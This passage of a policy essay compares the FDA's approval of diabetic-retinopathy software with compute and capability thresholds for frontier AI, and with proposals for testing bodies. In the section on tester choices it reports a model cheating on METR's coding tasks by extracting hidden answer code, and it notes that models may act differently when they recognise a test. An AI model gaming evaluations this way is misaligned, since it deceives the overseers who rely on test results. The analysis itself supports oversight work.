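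IDx had a sensible reason for leaving them out, because clinics are supposed to retest such patients or send them to a specialist. Still, a regulator with the same 85% goal and a stricter way of counting could have refused the product. There also appears to have been a lower threshold below the 85% goal. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated a worst case by counting all the experts' missing grades against the software, which reduced sensitivity to 80.7%. They maintain that even this would have been enough to reject the hypothesis that the software was inferior.

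The test conditions mattered even more than the counting. An almost identical version of the software had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory set of images, ten points higher than in the clinics. Abràmoff and colleagues suggest that the clinic trial was harder because novices took the pictures and because the experts' images were better and covered more of the retina than the software's. A rule that software must detect 85% of cases would mean little unless it also specified the patients, the photographers and the standard of comparison.

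### What the FDA required of later products

The authorisation created a new legal category, the "retinal diagnostic software device". According to BioCentury's *AI diagnostic software gets FDA approval for diabetic retinopathy*, later products of the same type could use a route that compared them with IDx-DR. On this route a maker has to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, which is usually easier than making the case for a new kind of product.

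The category came with a set of "special controls", requirements that apply to every product in it. In the text that Innolitics reproduces, a maker has to do the following, among other things:

- measure sensitivity and specificity, and how often positive and negative results are correct, with a confidence interval for each figure
- test the product under the conditions in which clinics will use it
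- measure how much the results vary with the operator and the camera
- provide a training programme and test whether it works
- set out in advance how large a technical change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

The FDA's special controls made the method of testing law but set no minimum score. The figures of 85% and 82.5% appear in the agency's account of the IDx-DR trial. The controls would not prevent the agency from accepting a sensitivity of 80% or insisting on 90%.

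Other products followed. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026), in 2020 the FDA cleared EyeArt, a product from the Californian company Eyenuk. Eyenuk reports a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 88% (*Artificial intelligence in managing retinal disease*, 2025). Records on Innolitics list a November 2022 decision for a product in the same category from another company, Aeye Health.

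EyeArt's results exceed both of the goals for IDx-DR, but they don't show what the FDA required of EyeArt, since a product can score 96% whether its goal was 85%, 95% or something else. Showing that 85% had become a de facto norm would require the goals that the FDA accepted for each later trial, and ideally its response to a company that proposed a lower one. High scores are weaker evidence because companies also seek them to attract customers.

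A cautious company would probably plan for at least 85%, since the FDA has published a case in which that goal was acceptable. It might aim higher, because it has to compare its product with one that achieved 87%. This is a guess about incentives, but it fits how drug makers described their behaviour to Parrillo.

The evidence submitted for a device can change even when its regulatory category doesn't. IDx, by then called Digital Diagnostics, submitted version 2.3 of its software under the same regulation as the original, as its *510(k) Summary* (2022) records. According to a summary on Innolitics, the company ran the modified software on an existing set of data, whereas the original had needed a trial with new patients. Reusing old data is cheaper, and it may be adequate for a modest change to software that has already passed a trial.

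Specifying the test in a regulation but not the passing score has advantages when a technology improves quickly, because a fixed score can become too easy within a few years and changing it takes a formal procedure. The drawback is that a company can't learn the passing score from the regulation, and has to work it out from earlier decisions or ask. California's SB 53 specifies neither the test nor the score, whereas the FDA's controls specify the test, which would at least let an outsider compare two products' results.

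### What testers of frontier AI lack

IDx couldn't lawfully sell its software for this purpose until the FDA agreed. Government testing of frontier models before release is still largely voluntary, and a testing body that can't stop a release can't build a record of refusals. If it finds serious problems, the developer may fix them, but in response to the finding rather than to a threat of losing D.

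The FDA also had a steady test to apply. Doctors had agreed on a scale for retinopathy long before the software existed, and expert readers could establish the right answer for nearly every patient. IDx froze the software before the trial began, so the FDA judged the same product that the trial had measured. Testers of frontier AI have no equally firm test of whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and they can't check by letting a novice try to make one.

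Finally, the few eye-disease products do the same job on the same kind of photograph, so each decision is a reasonable guide to the next. The FDA also has a long record with other products, which makes a threat of refusal believable even in a new category. Frontier models differ more from one generation to the next, and the existing record is discouraging. If a developer applied the formula from the model to the six Seoul signatories without a framework, and counted all six departures as accepted, it would estimate q at one in eight.

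## Compute counts and capability tests as thresholds

A body that supervises frontier AI first has to decide what to measure, whereas the FDA could ask that all eye-disease software detect the same disease in the same kind of patient. To treat developers alike, the supervisor needs wording that they all read the same way, a test that gives the same result when repeated, a pass mark they know in advance, and results that outsiders can check. Governments have mostly counted training compute, while companies have mostly tested for dangerous abilities. Compute is much easier to measure, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. Capability tests assess the danger more directly, but two competent testers can get very different results from the same model.

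### How 10^26 got into law

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, defined "dual-use foundation models" by abilities such as helping non-experts make biological weapons or automating cyberattacks, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2023). Such abilities are hard to see from outside, which is probably why the order also set a compute threshold.

One part of the order dealt with foreigners who rent computing power from American cloud companies. It told the Secretary of Commerce to decide which technical conditions made a model potentially useful for cyberattacks. Until the Secretary did so, the order applied this label to any model that required more than 10^26 operations and was trained in a single data centre, on machines with a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second (Federal Register, 2023). Machines running constantly at that speed would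 perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about twelve days.

The figure was therefore a placeholder. President Donald Trump revoked the whole order on 20 January 2025 (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025), but California legislators had already borrowed the number for a bill, SB 1047. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules and proposals by the think tank CSIS, reports that the bill would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of at least $100 million. For some fine-tuned models, which are existing models trained further, the thresholds were 10^25 operations and $10 million.

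Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that regulating only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. That objection applies almost as well to SB 53, which he signed a year later and which uses the same compute threshold. He may have minded less because SB 53 imposed much lighter duties.

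New York's legislators also began with 10^26 operations and $100 million. An early version of their RAISE Act had a second tier for cheaper models made by distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. They were probably thinking of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had released a capable and apparently inexpensive model in January 2025. The tier would not have covered developers who made an equally powerful small model by another technique, and the legislators dropped it from the final text. New York and Illinois both ended up with California's criteria, according to METR's summary of the laws.

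| Rule | Operations | Main further conditions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, cloud provision | 10^26 | One large, fast data centre | Revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26, or 10^25 if fine-tuned | Training cost of $100 million, or $10 million if fine-tuned | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for most duties | In effect since January 2026 |
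| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Same as SB 53 | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Same as SB 53 | Takes effect January 2027, with some duties a year later |
| EU AI Act, strictest tier | 10^25 | The AI Office can make exceptions in both directions | Applies since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |

CSIS attributes much of the similarity between these rules to the people who worked on them. State legislators coordinated with one another, and the same few companies, campaign groups and academics advised on several of the texts. Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported SB 1047 and then helped lead the drafting of the EU's code of practice. The EU's negotiators also used the order's figure as a reference point, though they chose one ten times lower.

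States also have practical reasons to copy a number. A legislator who proposed 3 × 10^25 would have to explain why, whereas 10^26 already had a precedent. Companies that have worked out whether one state's law covers them don't have to start again when the next state uses the same number. These are good reasons for states to agree on a figure, but they don't show that 10^26 is the right one.

In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates how much compute developers use, listed three models above the American threshold of 10^26: OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. It listed about fifteen more between the EU's threshold of 10^25 and the American one. On those estimates, the EU's threshold covers about six times as many models.

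### What a compute count misses

A compute threshold meets most of the requirements for uniform application. A developer can estimate the total before training starts by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time, with an allowance for idle capacity. The developer doesn't need to employ anyone who understands biological weapons. Two engineers with the same records should get about the same answer, and the threshold is set in the statute. Outsiders usually don't have those records. Even Epoch AI's estimates are uncertain and could easily put a model near the threshold on the wrong side.

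Deciding which operations to count is also difficult. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives the example of a large model that generates training data for a smaller one. If the large model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and the small one took 3 × 10^25, the small model crosses the American threshold only if the regulator also counts the large model's training. Developers also use a great deal of compute on experiments before the final training run, and Epoch AI excludes these experiments from its figures.

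The larger problem is that developers can make better models with less compute. OpenAI very likely used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train its predecessor, GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding. Developers train a model in two main stages. In pre-training, it learns from an enormous amount of text, and in post-training, they refine it with more specialised practice. Until recently, most language models got about 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training. Then, around September 2024, researchers found much better ways to use post-training to improve a model's reasoning.

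Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods let a developer cut pre-training tenfold and get the same performance. In its illustrative example, a model that once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training would now need $20 million and $2 million. If compute fell in proportion to cost, a model that once took 5 × 10^26 operations would take about 5.4 × 10^25. No American state's threshold would cover the new model, even though its abilities would be the same.

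This seems to have happened with GPT-5. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations of pre-training if OpenAI had kept to its earlier trend, but it is not on the list of models above 10^26. If OpenAI released a similar model today, California would still regulate the company because it has trained GPT-4.5. But SB 53 requires a release report only for models above that threshold, so OpenAI might not have to publish one for the new model, even though it is better than GPT-4.5.

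Epoch AI expected this to be temporary. Expanding post-training added little compute while it was a small part of the total, but developers were expanding it so fast that it would soon be a large part. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. If that is the general pattern, the best models will usually exceed 10^26 again, though smaller models that match them a year or two later may still fall below it.

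### How governments can change the numbers

An outdated threshold does less harm if someone can change it quickly. Under Executive Order 14110, the Secretary of Commerce could have replaced the interim threshold without going to Congress, and revised the replacement whenever necessary. But a new president could end this arrangement in a day.

California's figure is harder to remove or correct. The Department of Technology can only use its annual advice to recommend a change, and the legislature then has to amend the statute. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have had the Attorney General report to the legislature if smaller developers came to pose a catastrophic risk, but the law wouldn't have covered those developers until the legislature passed another law. New York's and Illinois's legislatures can also amend their statutes, but if the three states amend at different times, they will no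 longer share a threshold.

The EU's rules are more flexible. The European Commission can amend the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. The AI Office can also exempt individual models above the threshold or include ones below it, so it could regulate an efficient but dangerous model without waiting for a change in the law.

This discretion makes the threshold less predictable. A developer whose model was trained with 8 × 10^24 operations can't be sure that the strictest duties won't apply, and a developer at 2 × 10^25 has a reason to ask for an exemption. The AI Office could reduce this uncertainty by publishing its reasons for each decision and deciding later cases consistently, as Parrillo recommends to American agencies.

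### Three companies' thresholds for cyberattacks

Capability thresholds avoid the problem of efficient models, because they apply to what a model can do regardless of how its developer trained it. But companies define them differently. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares how three leading developers word their cyberattack thresholds.

- Google DeepMind's threshold concerns harm. A model reaches it by helping with high-impact attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.
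- OpenAI's thresholds concern ability. A model is "High" if it can automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or can automate the discovery and exploitation of useful weaknesses. It is "Critical" if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in many well-defended critical systems without human help.
- Anthropic has no cyber threshold. An earlier version of its policy had left the exact level undecided, and version 3.0 dropped the category.

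A model could easily meet one company's definition and not another's. Suppose a model can automate an attack, but its developer gives access only to a few vetted security firms. The model would count as High under OpenAI's definition but might not reach Google DeepMind's threshold, because few attackers could use it. Words such as "reasonably", "sufficient" and "severe" leave more room for disagreement, and a company can interpret them while racing commercial rivals.

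Two releases in April 2026 show how the definitions can matter. Testers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. OpenAI classified its model as High, added safeguards and set up a programme for trusted users. No cyber threshold in Anthropic's policy applied to Mythos. Anthropic still restricted the model's release, as CSIS notes, but it could have released Mythos to everyone without crossing a cyber threshold of its own.

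### A common floor for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum threshold for all three companies, though each could set a stricter one. A model would reach the first level once it sometimes completed the simulated attack. Testers would fix the number of attempts beforehand, use the same supporting software each time, and limit the model to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text it reads and writes. Higher levels would cover finding weaknesses independently and breaking into well-defended targets.

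The test result can depend on the token limit. In earlier research on the same simulation, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A model that fails ten times at 100 million tokens might succeed with more, so a threshold is fixed only if it specifies the limit.

Ten attempts is also a small sample. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of failing all ten. Two laboratories could therefore test the same model properly and disagree about whether it had reached the floor. With 60 attempts, the chance of no successes falls to about 5%.

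Anterola and colleagues worry about the opposite error, in which one lucky run puts a model over the threshold. They propose requiring the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. But with the Clopper–Pearson method they choose, any success at all meets that requirement. One success in ten attempts gives a 95% interval that starts at about 0.25%. To keep one lucky run from being enough, the rule would need to require more, such as two successes.

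They also offer a way to translate abilities into harm:

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × harm per success.

Anterola and colleagues give the example of ransomware, which criminals use to lock a company's data and demand payment to release it. They assume that large companies face 50,000 such attempts a year without AI, and that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add 10%, or 5,000. If 60% of the additional attempts succeed, as in the simulation, and each success causes $4 million of harm, the additional harm is 5,000 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion a year.

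Adding up ten kinds of attack gives $67.9 billion a year. The researchers say that most of the inputs are their own assumptions, and they chose the baseline figures to add up to an outside estimate of $500 billion for global cybercrime. That estimate has a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The 60% success rate is also doubtful, because real companies don't all have the same network as the simulation. When Anterola and colleagues multiplied separate estimates for each phase of an attack, they got a success rate of only 8.4%, which would reduce the $12 billion to about $1.7 billion.

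The calculation gives little support to the proposed floor. It estimates that even a model that never completed the simulated attack would add $49.9 billion of harm a year, mostly by helping with phishing and other common crimes. That is about 50 times the $1 billion reference point that Anterola and colleagues take from SB 53, though the comparison is loose because SB 53 uses that figure for damage from a single incident. They justify the floor separately, by the change from models that never completed the attack to models that sometimes do. This seems wise, since far more people can check whether a model has completed an attack than can check the $49.9 billion estimate.

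The formula is more useful for comparing ways of releasing a model. On the central figures, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of the level under public access to bring the harm below $1 billion. The exact percentage isn't reliable, but a regulator could ask a developer to show how many attackers its "trusted access" programme excludes.

Anterola and colleagues use a different method for AI that speeds up AI research, comparing companies' thresholds by the extra months of progress they imply. Anthropic's threshold is roughly a doubling of the normal rate of progress over a year, which gives (2 − 1) × 12 = 12 extra months. OpenAI's is five times the 2024 rate for "several months". If that means three months, it also gives (5 − 1) × 3 = 12 extra months. Anterola and colleagues therefore propose a common threshold of five times the normal rate for at least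 three months. Google DeepMind's wording, "substantially accelerating", is vague enough to fit this threshold.

They tried this on Mythos Preview using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Anthropic's best score had risen by 16 points in 134 days, about 2.7 times the earlier rate. This speedup was well below the proposed threshold. It was above Anthropic's factor of two, but had not lasted a full year. Anthropic had calculated the scores from its own selection of tests, and outsiders couldn't compare them directly with the public index.

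### Why there is no biological floor yet

The companies agree more closely about biological weapons. All three set their lower threshold roughly at a model's ability to give significant help to people with limited expertise or resources. Yet Anterola and colleagues conclude that the evidence is too weak to set a common minimum, and that better wording wouldn't solve the problem. Anthropic has said that it is hard to be confident whether a model crosses its lower threshold.

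The formula for expected harm requires estimates of the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm caused. Cybercrime is common enough for researchers to count attempts and losses and correct their estimates. Sophisticated biological attacks are too rare to provide such a record, so researchers have to ask experts how likely a hypothetical attacker would be to succeed, and they can't check the answers against real attacks.

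The overall danger is also difficult to infer from the parts that researchers can test. An attacker must complete several stages, from planning to laboratory work and delivery. Suppose the chance of making a workable plan is 50%, and the chance of then completing all the practical work is 1 in 1,000. A model that made planning certain to succeed would raise the overall chance from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 1,000. It would do very well on a test of planning, but nearly all attackers would still fail at the practical work.

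Existing tests mostly cover knowledge and planning, and leading models score so close to the maximum on some of them that those tests can't measure further improvement. There is no agreed test of how much AI helps with the later practical stages. Those stages may also become less of a barrier, because automated laboratories and AI tools for biological design are making some of the work easier. An attacker may have more than one way to complete a stage, in which case simply multiplying probabilities would understate the attacker's chance of success.

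Anthropic's "uplift trials", which measure how much a model improves people's work, come closest to covering the whole process. Claude Opus 4 improved scores by a factor of 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just below the threshold of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. Anthropic then judged Claude Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and Anthropic reported no confidence intervals, so the gap between 1.97 and 2 could be chance, and outsiders can't repeat the trials to check.

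Anterola and colleagues specify what a floor would require. Experts would estimate how much AI helps at each of the practical stages and state how uncertain they are about each estimate. Researchers would then simulate many combinations of these estimates. A model would reach the floor if, for example, it at least doubled the chance of a successful attack at the 90th percentile of the simulations. Nobody has yet produced suitable estimates, so this is still a research plan.

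### How the tester's choices change the result

Even a well-designed test leaves choices to the tester. In June 2026 METR tried to measure the "50% time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, then calculates the length of task that the model completes half the time.

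GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR (2026) reports the results under each way of scoring these cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
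| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

If a regulator had set a threshold of 50 hours, the model would fall below it under METR's usual rule and above it under either of the others. Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the test is meant to measure whether the model can do the work. But breaking into the scoring system also demonstrates an ability, and that ability might be the relevant one for some risks.

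METR considered none of the three figures robust. It relied on other test results from OpenAI and on the general trend to judge that the model's abilities were not significantly beyond those of other leading models. That expert judgment may well be right, but another expert could disagree. METR also suspected that its prompts and the exact wording of the tasks affected how often the model cheated.

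Outsiders also have difficulty checking such results. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions after the review, but OpenAI had the legal right to block any that depended on confidential information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

The software around a model, known as a harness, can matter as much as the scoring. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games that come without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, gives the same model's best scores as 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with another. In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The other uses OpenAI's own features to preserve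 the model's hidden reasoning and condense long conversations.

The model's reasoning effort setting also affected its scores, but mostly in the standard harness, where they ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. In the harness with OpenAI's features, they ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%.

ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test for dangerous abilities, but anyone who does will face the same choice between a standard harness and each company's own. A standard harness is fairer for comparing companies because they all take the same test, but a company's own harness is probably a better guide to what its customers, including malicious ones, can do with the model. A regulator that used only the standard harness could therefore badly underestimate a danger. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, which works for a leaderboard, but a regulator would have to decide beforehand which score counted.

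Test scores from different harnesses are easy to confuse. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many news reports, including TNW's own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The 7.8% came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison was with Astra's 62.7%. The improvement was still huge, but the mistake made it look much bigger. Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested.

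### Tests that models outgrow

The 85% goal for eye-disease software can stay useful for years because the disease doesn't change. Tests for frontier AI become outdated much faster as models improve. Anterola and colleagues rejected Cybench, a well-known set of cybersecurity problems, because models already solved about 93% of it. They also avoided using METR's time horizon to measure progress because the best models could complete nearly all the tasks in its suite. GPT-6 Astra scores close to the maximum on ARC-AGI-3.

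A test that has become too easy can still show that a model has passed a low threshold, but not whether it has reached a higher one. That requires a new test, and a score of 40% on the new test has no obvious relation to 90% on the old one. Developers can then no longer use much of the record of past decisions to predict the next one. If the test is replaced every year, a testing body may never judge enough models by the same standard to make its threshold binding in practice. It could keep some old tasks in each new version so that results can be compared, at least until models solve all of those too.

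The American state laws combine the two measures awkwardly. Compute determines which developers the law covers, and each developer's own capability thresholds determine what that developer must do about a dangerous model. The compute threshold is therefore the only uniform measure, but it tracks danger poorly. As Anterola and colleagues point out, California can't fine a developer for failing to meet a shared minimum standard. A better system would use compute to choose which models must undergo a common capability test. It would also need a body with enough access to run the test and enough authority to settle disputes about cheating, harnesses and the number of attempts.

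## Who could apply one standard to all frontier developers

In the EU, the AI Office can fine developers. Elsewhere, no single body in early December 2026 clearly had both access to frontier models before release and power over their release. Testers and auditors depended on the developers' consent. The US Commerce Department had forced a frontier model offline, but under export law and without a published test.

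| Candidate | What it checks | Source of its authority | What it can do after a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | Dangerous abilities | Agreements with developers | Warn the developer and other officials |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | Dangerous abilities and safeguards | Agreements with developers | Warn the developer, publish findings |
| Commerce Department (US) | No routine check | Export-control law | Cut off access to a model |
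| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Undecided | Consent of its members | Not announced |
| Evaluators embedded at Anthropic | The company's work, from inside | Anthropic's promise | Depends on their terms with Anthropic |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Whether a company's controls work as intended | Contract with the company | Report to a committee of its board |
| Auditors designated under California's SB 813 | Controls needed to comply with state law | Contract with the company | Report to the company |

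### Government testing by agreement

CAISI made its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. The agreements let it study major new models before and after release but gave it no power to block a release. It also planned to suggest safety improvements. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops measurement standards and doesn't regulate companies.

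CAISI can test a model without an agreement with its developer if the weights are public. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of downloadable models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It needs an American company's permission to examine a closed model before release. However, by the time CAISI can download an open model, nobody can recall it.

The UK AI Security Institute works in much the same way. It has said it isn't a regulator and doesn't certify models as safe. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, then published their findings. The same testers examined two competitors' models, which was a step towards applying one standard, but the tests had no pass mark.

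Britain may try to get more influence through diplomacy. According to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), the government wants to use its G20 presidency to form a regulatory coalition of willing countries, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham planned to outline his ideas in December. On 4 December King Charles III launched a set of principles for AI at a reception that executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies attended. One principle is that developers and deployers should share responsibility for foreseeable harms. The principles aren't meant to shape a future regulatory system, so they don't help the institute refuse a model.

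The US government has gone further towards a routine review, though still a voluntary one. President Trump signed an executive order on AI innovation and security on 2 June 2026. A draft from May proposed giving the government access to frontier models 90 days before release, but the signed order reduced this to 30 days. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, cites a consultant who said that Trump had delayed signing the stricter version after industry objections. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the final order.

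In early August, White House officials reviewed the resulting framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026), a personal blog post, lists a classified threshold among the framework's features. Secrecy may be justified if publishing the threshold would tell attackers which abilities to look for. But outsiders can't check whether officials apply a secret threshold equally, and a developer without access to it can't plan around it.

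ETV Bharat reports that some people in the industry doubt CAISI has enough expertise and money to examine increasingly complex models. They may well be right, although companies that want to run their own standards body have an interest in raising that doubt.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, placed both models under export controls. Anthropic had to disable them worldwide overnight and restored access about two weeks later, after negotiating with the government. TechCentral, a South African technology news site, reports that researchers at Amazon had already got around one of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic says they simply asked the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. The model identified vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit them.

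The legal basis was export control, which governments developed mainly for physical goods, whereas Anthropic was supplying an online service. Export rules restrict supply to foreigners, but American customers lost access too. This was probably because US rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, and Anthropic could hardly check every user's nationality overnight. The two sides settled the matter by negotiation, so it is unclear whether a court would accept this use of the law.

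Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was and presented evidence that less capable models from its rivals could do the same thing. If that evidence is right, the government treated similar cases differently, because Lutnick's order covered only Anthropic's models.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that the order had become "a standing policy tool" that officials could use against any company they found inconvenient. The power remains, and developers now know that a commerce secretary is willing to use it. But the order set no precedent that another developer could follow. Anthropic said the negotiation had no rules, protocol or playbook. Another developer would want to know which norm Anthropic had broken in order to estimate its own risk. If the norm was against releasing a model with a safeguard that someone could get around, most developers have probably broken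 it too.

The suspension looks like a single act so far, but it could start a norm if the Commerce Department published the test it applied and used the same test on the next developer.

The risk of a shutdown also gives developers only a modest reason to accept a 30-day review. If each lost day costs the same, a company wouldn't wait 30 days to avoid a 14-day shutdown, even if the shutdown were certain. But a shutdown probably costs more per day than a delayed launch, because customers have already built products on the model, and the next shutdown might last longer. A review can also overlap with other launch preparations. So a developer might reasonably choose the review, but only if it strongly feared a shutdown order or expected the review to cause little delay.

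### Hassabis's plan for a compulsory test

Demis Hassabis published his plan in July 2026, about a month after the suspension, while he was still running Google's AI work. He gave up that role in August and is now chair of Google DeepMind. His plan is unusually explicit about how to make a voluntary practice binding.

He proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American brokers under government oversight. AI companies would fund the body, which would need a lot of money for skilled staff and computing power. Independent technical experts would hold a majority on its board, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. The body would test for dangerous abilities in cyberattacks and biology, and for deceptive or autonomous behaviour.

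In the first stage, developers would voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release, the same period as in Trump's June order. Once the body had shown its assessment was "effective and robust", developers would have to pass it before deploying a frontier model in the United States. The rule would cover open and closed models from any country but exempt start-ups and academic systems. Hassabis hoped to have the body operating by the end of 2026.

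The voluntary stage would let the body correct its tests before a mistake could keep a product off the market. It would also give developers a record they could use to predict later decisions. Hassabis thinks companies will take part because being tested shows that a laboratory matters, which he called a "prestige kind of asset". That could attract companies that expect to do well, but those that expect a bad result have much less to gain.

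Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, objected that comparable international bodies, such as the Basel committee on banking, had worked because ignoring them carried real penalties. With voluntary compliance, he said, "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard". Hassabis's second stage would answer this objection if it happens. A private body can't close the American market on its own. FINRA has power because federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join it, and it can fine or expel them. An AI body would need a similar law, or a government agency willing to enforce its results.

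It is also unclear who would decide whether the tests work well enough to be compulsory, or how. A reasonable standard might be that they give the same result when repeated and find dangers that the companies' own tests missed. Cyber tests might meet that standard fairly soon, but biological tests probably couldn't, so the body might have to make its tests compulsory one risk at a time.

A successful voluntary stage could also be misleading. A developer has little reason to argue about the harness or the number of attempts when failing a test has no consequences, but it would have a strong reason once failure could shut it out of the American market. The body would learn how well its procedures hold up in such disputes only after the test became compulsory.

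TechCentral questions whether the plan would have prevented the June suspension. Under Hassabis's system, the body would have tested Fable 5 by a published protocol, and Anthropic would have fixed later flaws through an orderly process. That would have been an improvement, but the Commerce Department could still have used its export powers.

The plan's power over Chinese companies is also doubtful. A company that sells access to its model in the United States could lose those sales under an American ban. But if a company publishes its weights, it can let people download them from anywhere, so a ban might affect mainly the cloud companies that host the model.

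### Amodei's alternative

Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI praised Hassabis's plan within about a day. Dario Amodei agreed with the general direction but wanted a different institution. In a June essay, he had argued for a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which Congress would empower to block unsafe models. The aviation agency must certify a new type of airliner before airlines can carry passengers in it.

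An agency of this kind could refuse models from its first day and so start building the record of refusals that makes a threshold believable. It would ordinarily have to give reasons, which a company could challenge in court. As far as is publicly known, Anthropic had neither protection in its June negotiation.

The practical objection is that Congress would have to create the agency. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that technology had made an earlier House report on AI obsolete and that consensus was "elusive" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump opposes federal legislation. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior AI adviser until the end of June, told the Financial Times that "there will not be an FDA for AI".

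Hassabis and Amodei also differ on timing. Hassabis would improve the test before giving anyone the power to block a release, which reduces the risk of blocking harmless models. Amodei would create that power sooner, to reduce the risk that someone releases a catastrophic model while the test is still being tried out. The better choice depends on how soon such a model is likely to arrive. Hassabis believes artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking) is probably only a few years away. If he is right, a long period of voluntary testing is hard to defend.

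Either body could also be used for political ends. A president usually chooses an agency's leaders, and a private body that relies on federal backing may struggle to resist pressure from the White House. An independent board would help, but neither proposal would stop an administration from using other powers against a company it disliked.

### Opposition, entry barriers and antitrust

Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards. He thinks each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products, with no public or private body governing the whole field. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, has also questioned new oversight, and said in September that warnings about AI destroying humanity were "not grounded on science". Both men have commercial reasons to oppose restrictions, though their opponents have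 commercial interests too. Meta competes with the companies behind the plan, and Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone who trains large models.

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. According to The Straits Times, he accepts that AI needs guardrails. His complaint is about who writes them and who gets to take part. Cohere's own safety framework scored lowest of the twelve in the December 2025 assessment, so the company might have trouble meeting a strict standard, though that doesn't make his complaint wrong.

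A standard can keep competitors out even if nobody intends it to. Suppose preparing a model for testing costs a hypothetical $10 million. That would be 0.02% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year and 10% for one that takes in $100 million. A month's delay may also hurt a company with one product more than one with many.

Hassabis's main reply is the exemption for start-ups and academic systems, and he would also give open-source developers a place on the board. The exemption helps companies well behind the frontier, but it is less useful to a small company that has just caught up, which is the competitor the leading laboratories have most reason to fear. Exempting that company permanently would leave a dangerous model untested merely because its developer was small. Charging for tests according to revenue would reduce the burden on the company while still requiring its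 models to be tested.

Antitrust law makes it riskier for competitors to run such a body themselves. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. US courts often accept standards that competitors write together, because such standards can make products safer, but the courts are less tolerant when companies manipulate the process to exclude a rival.

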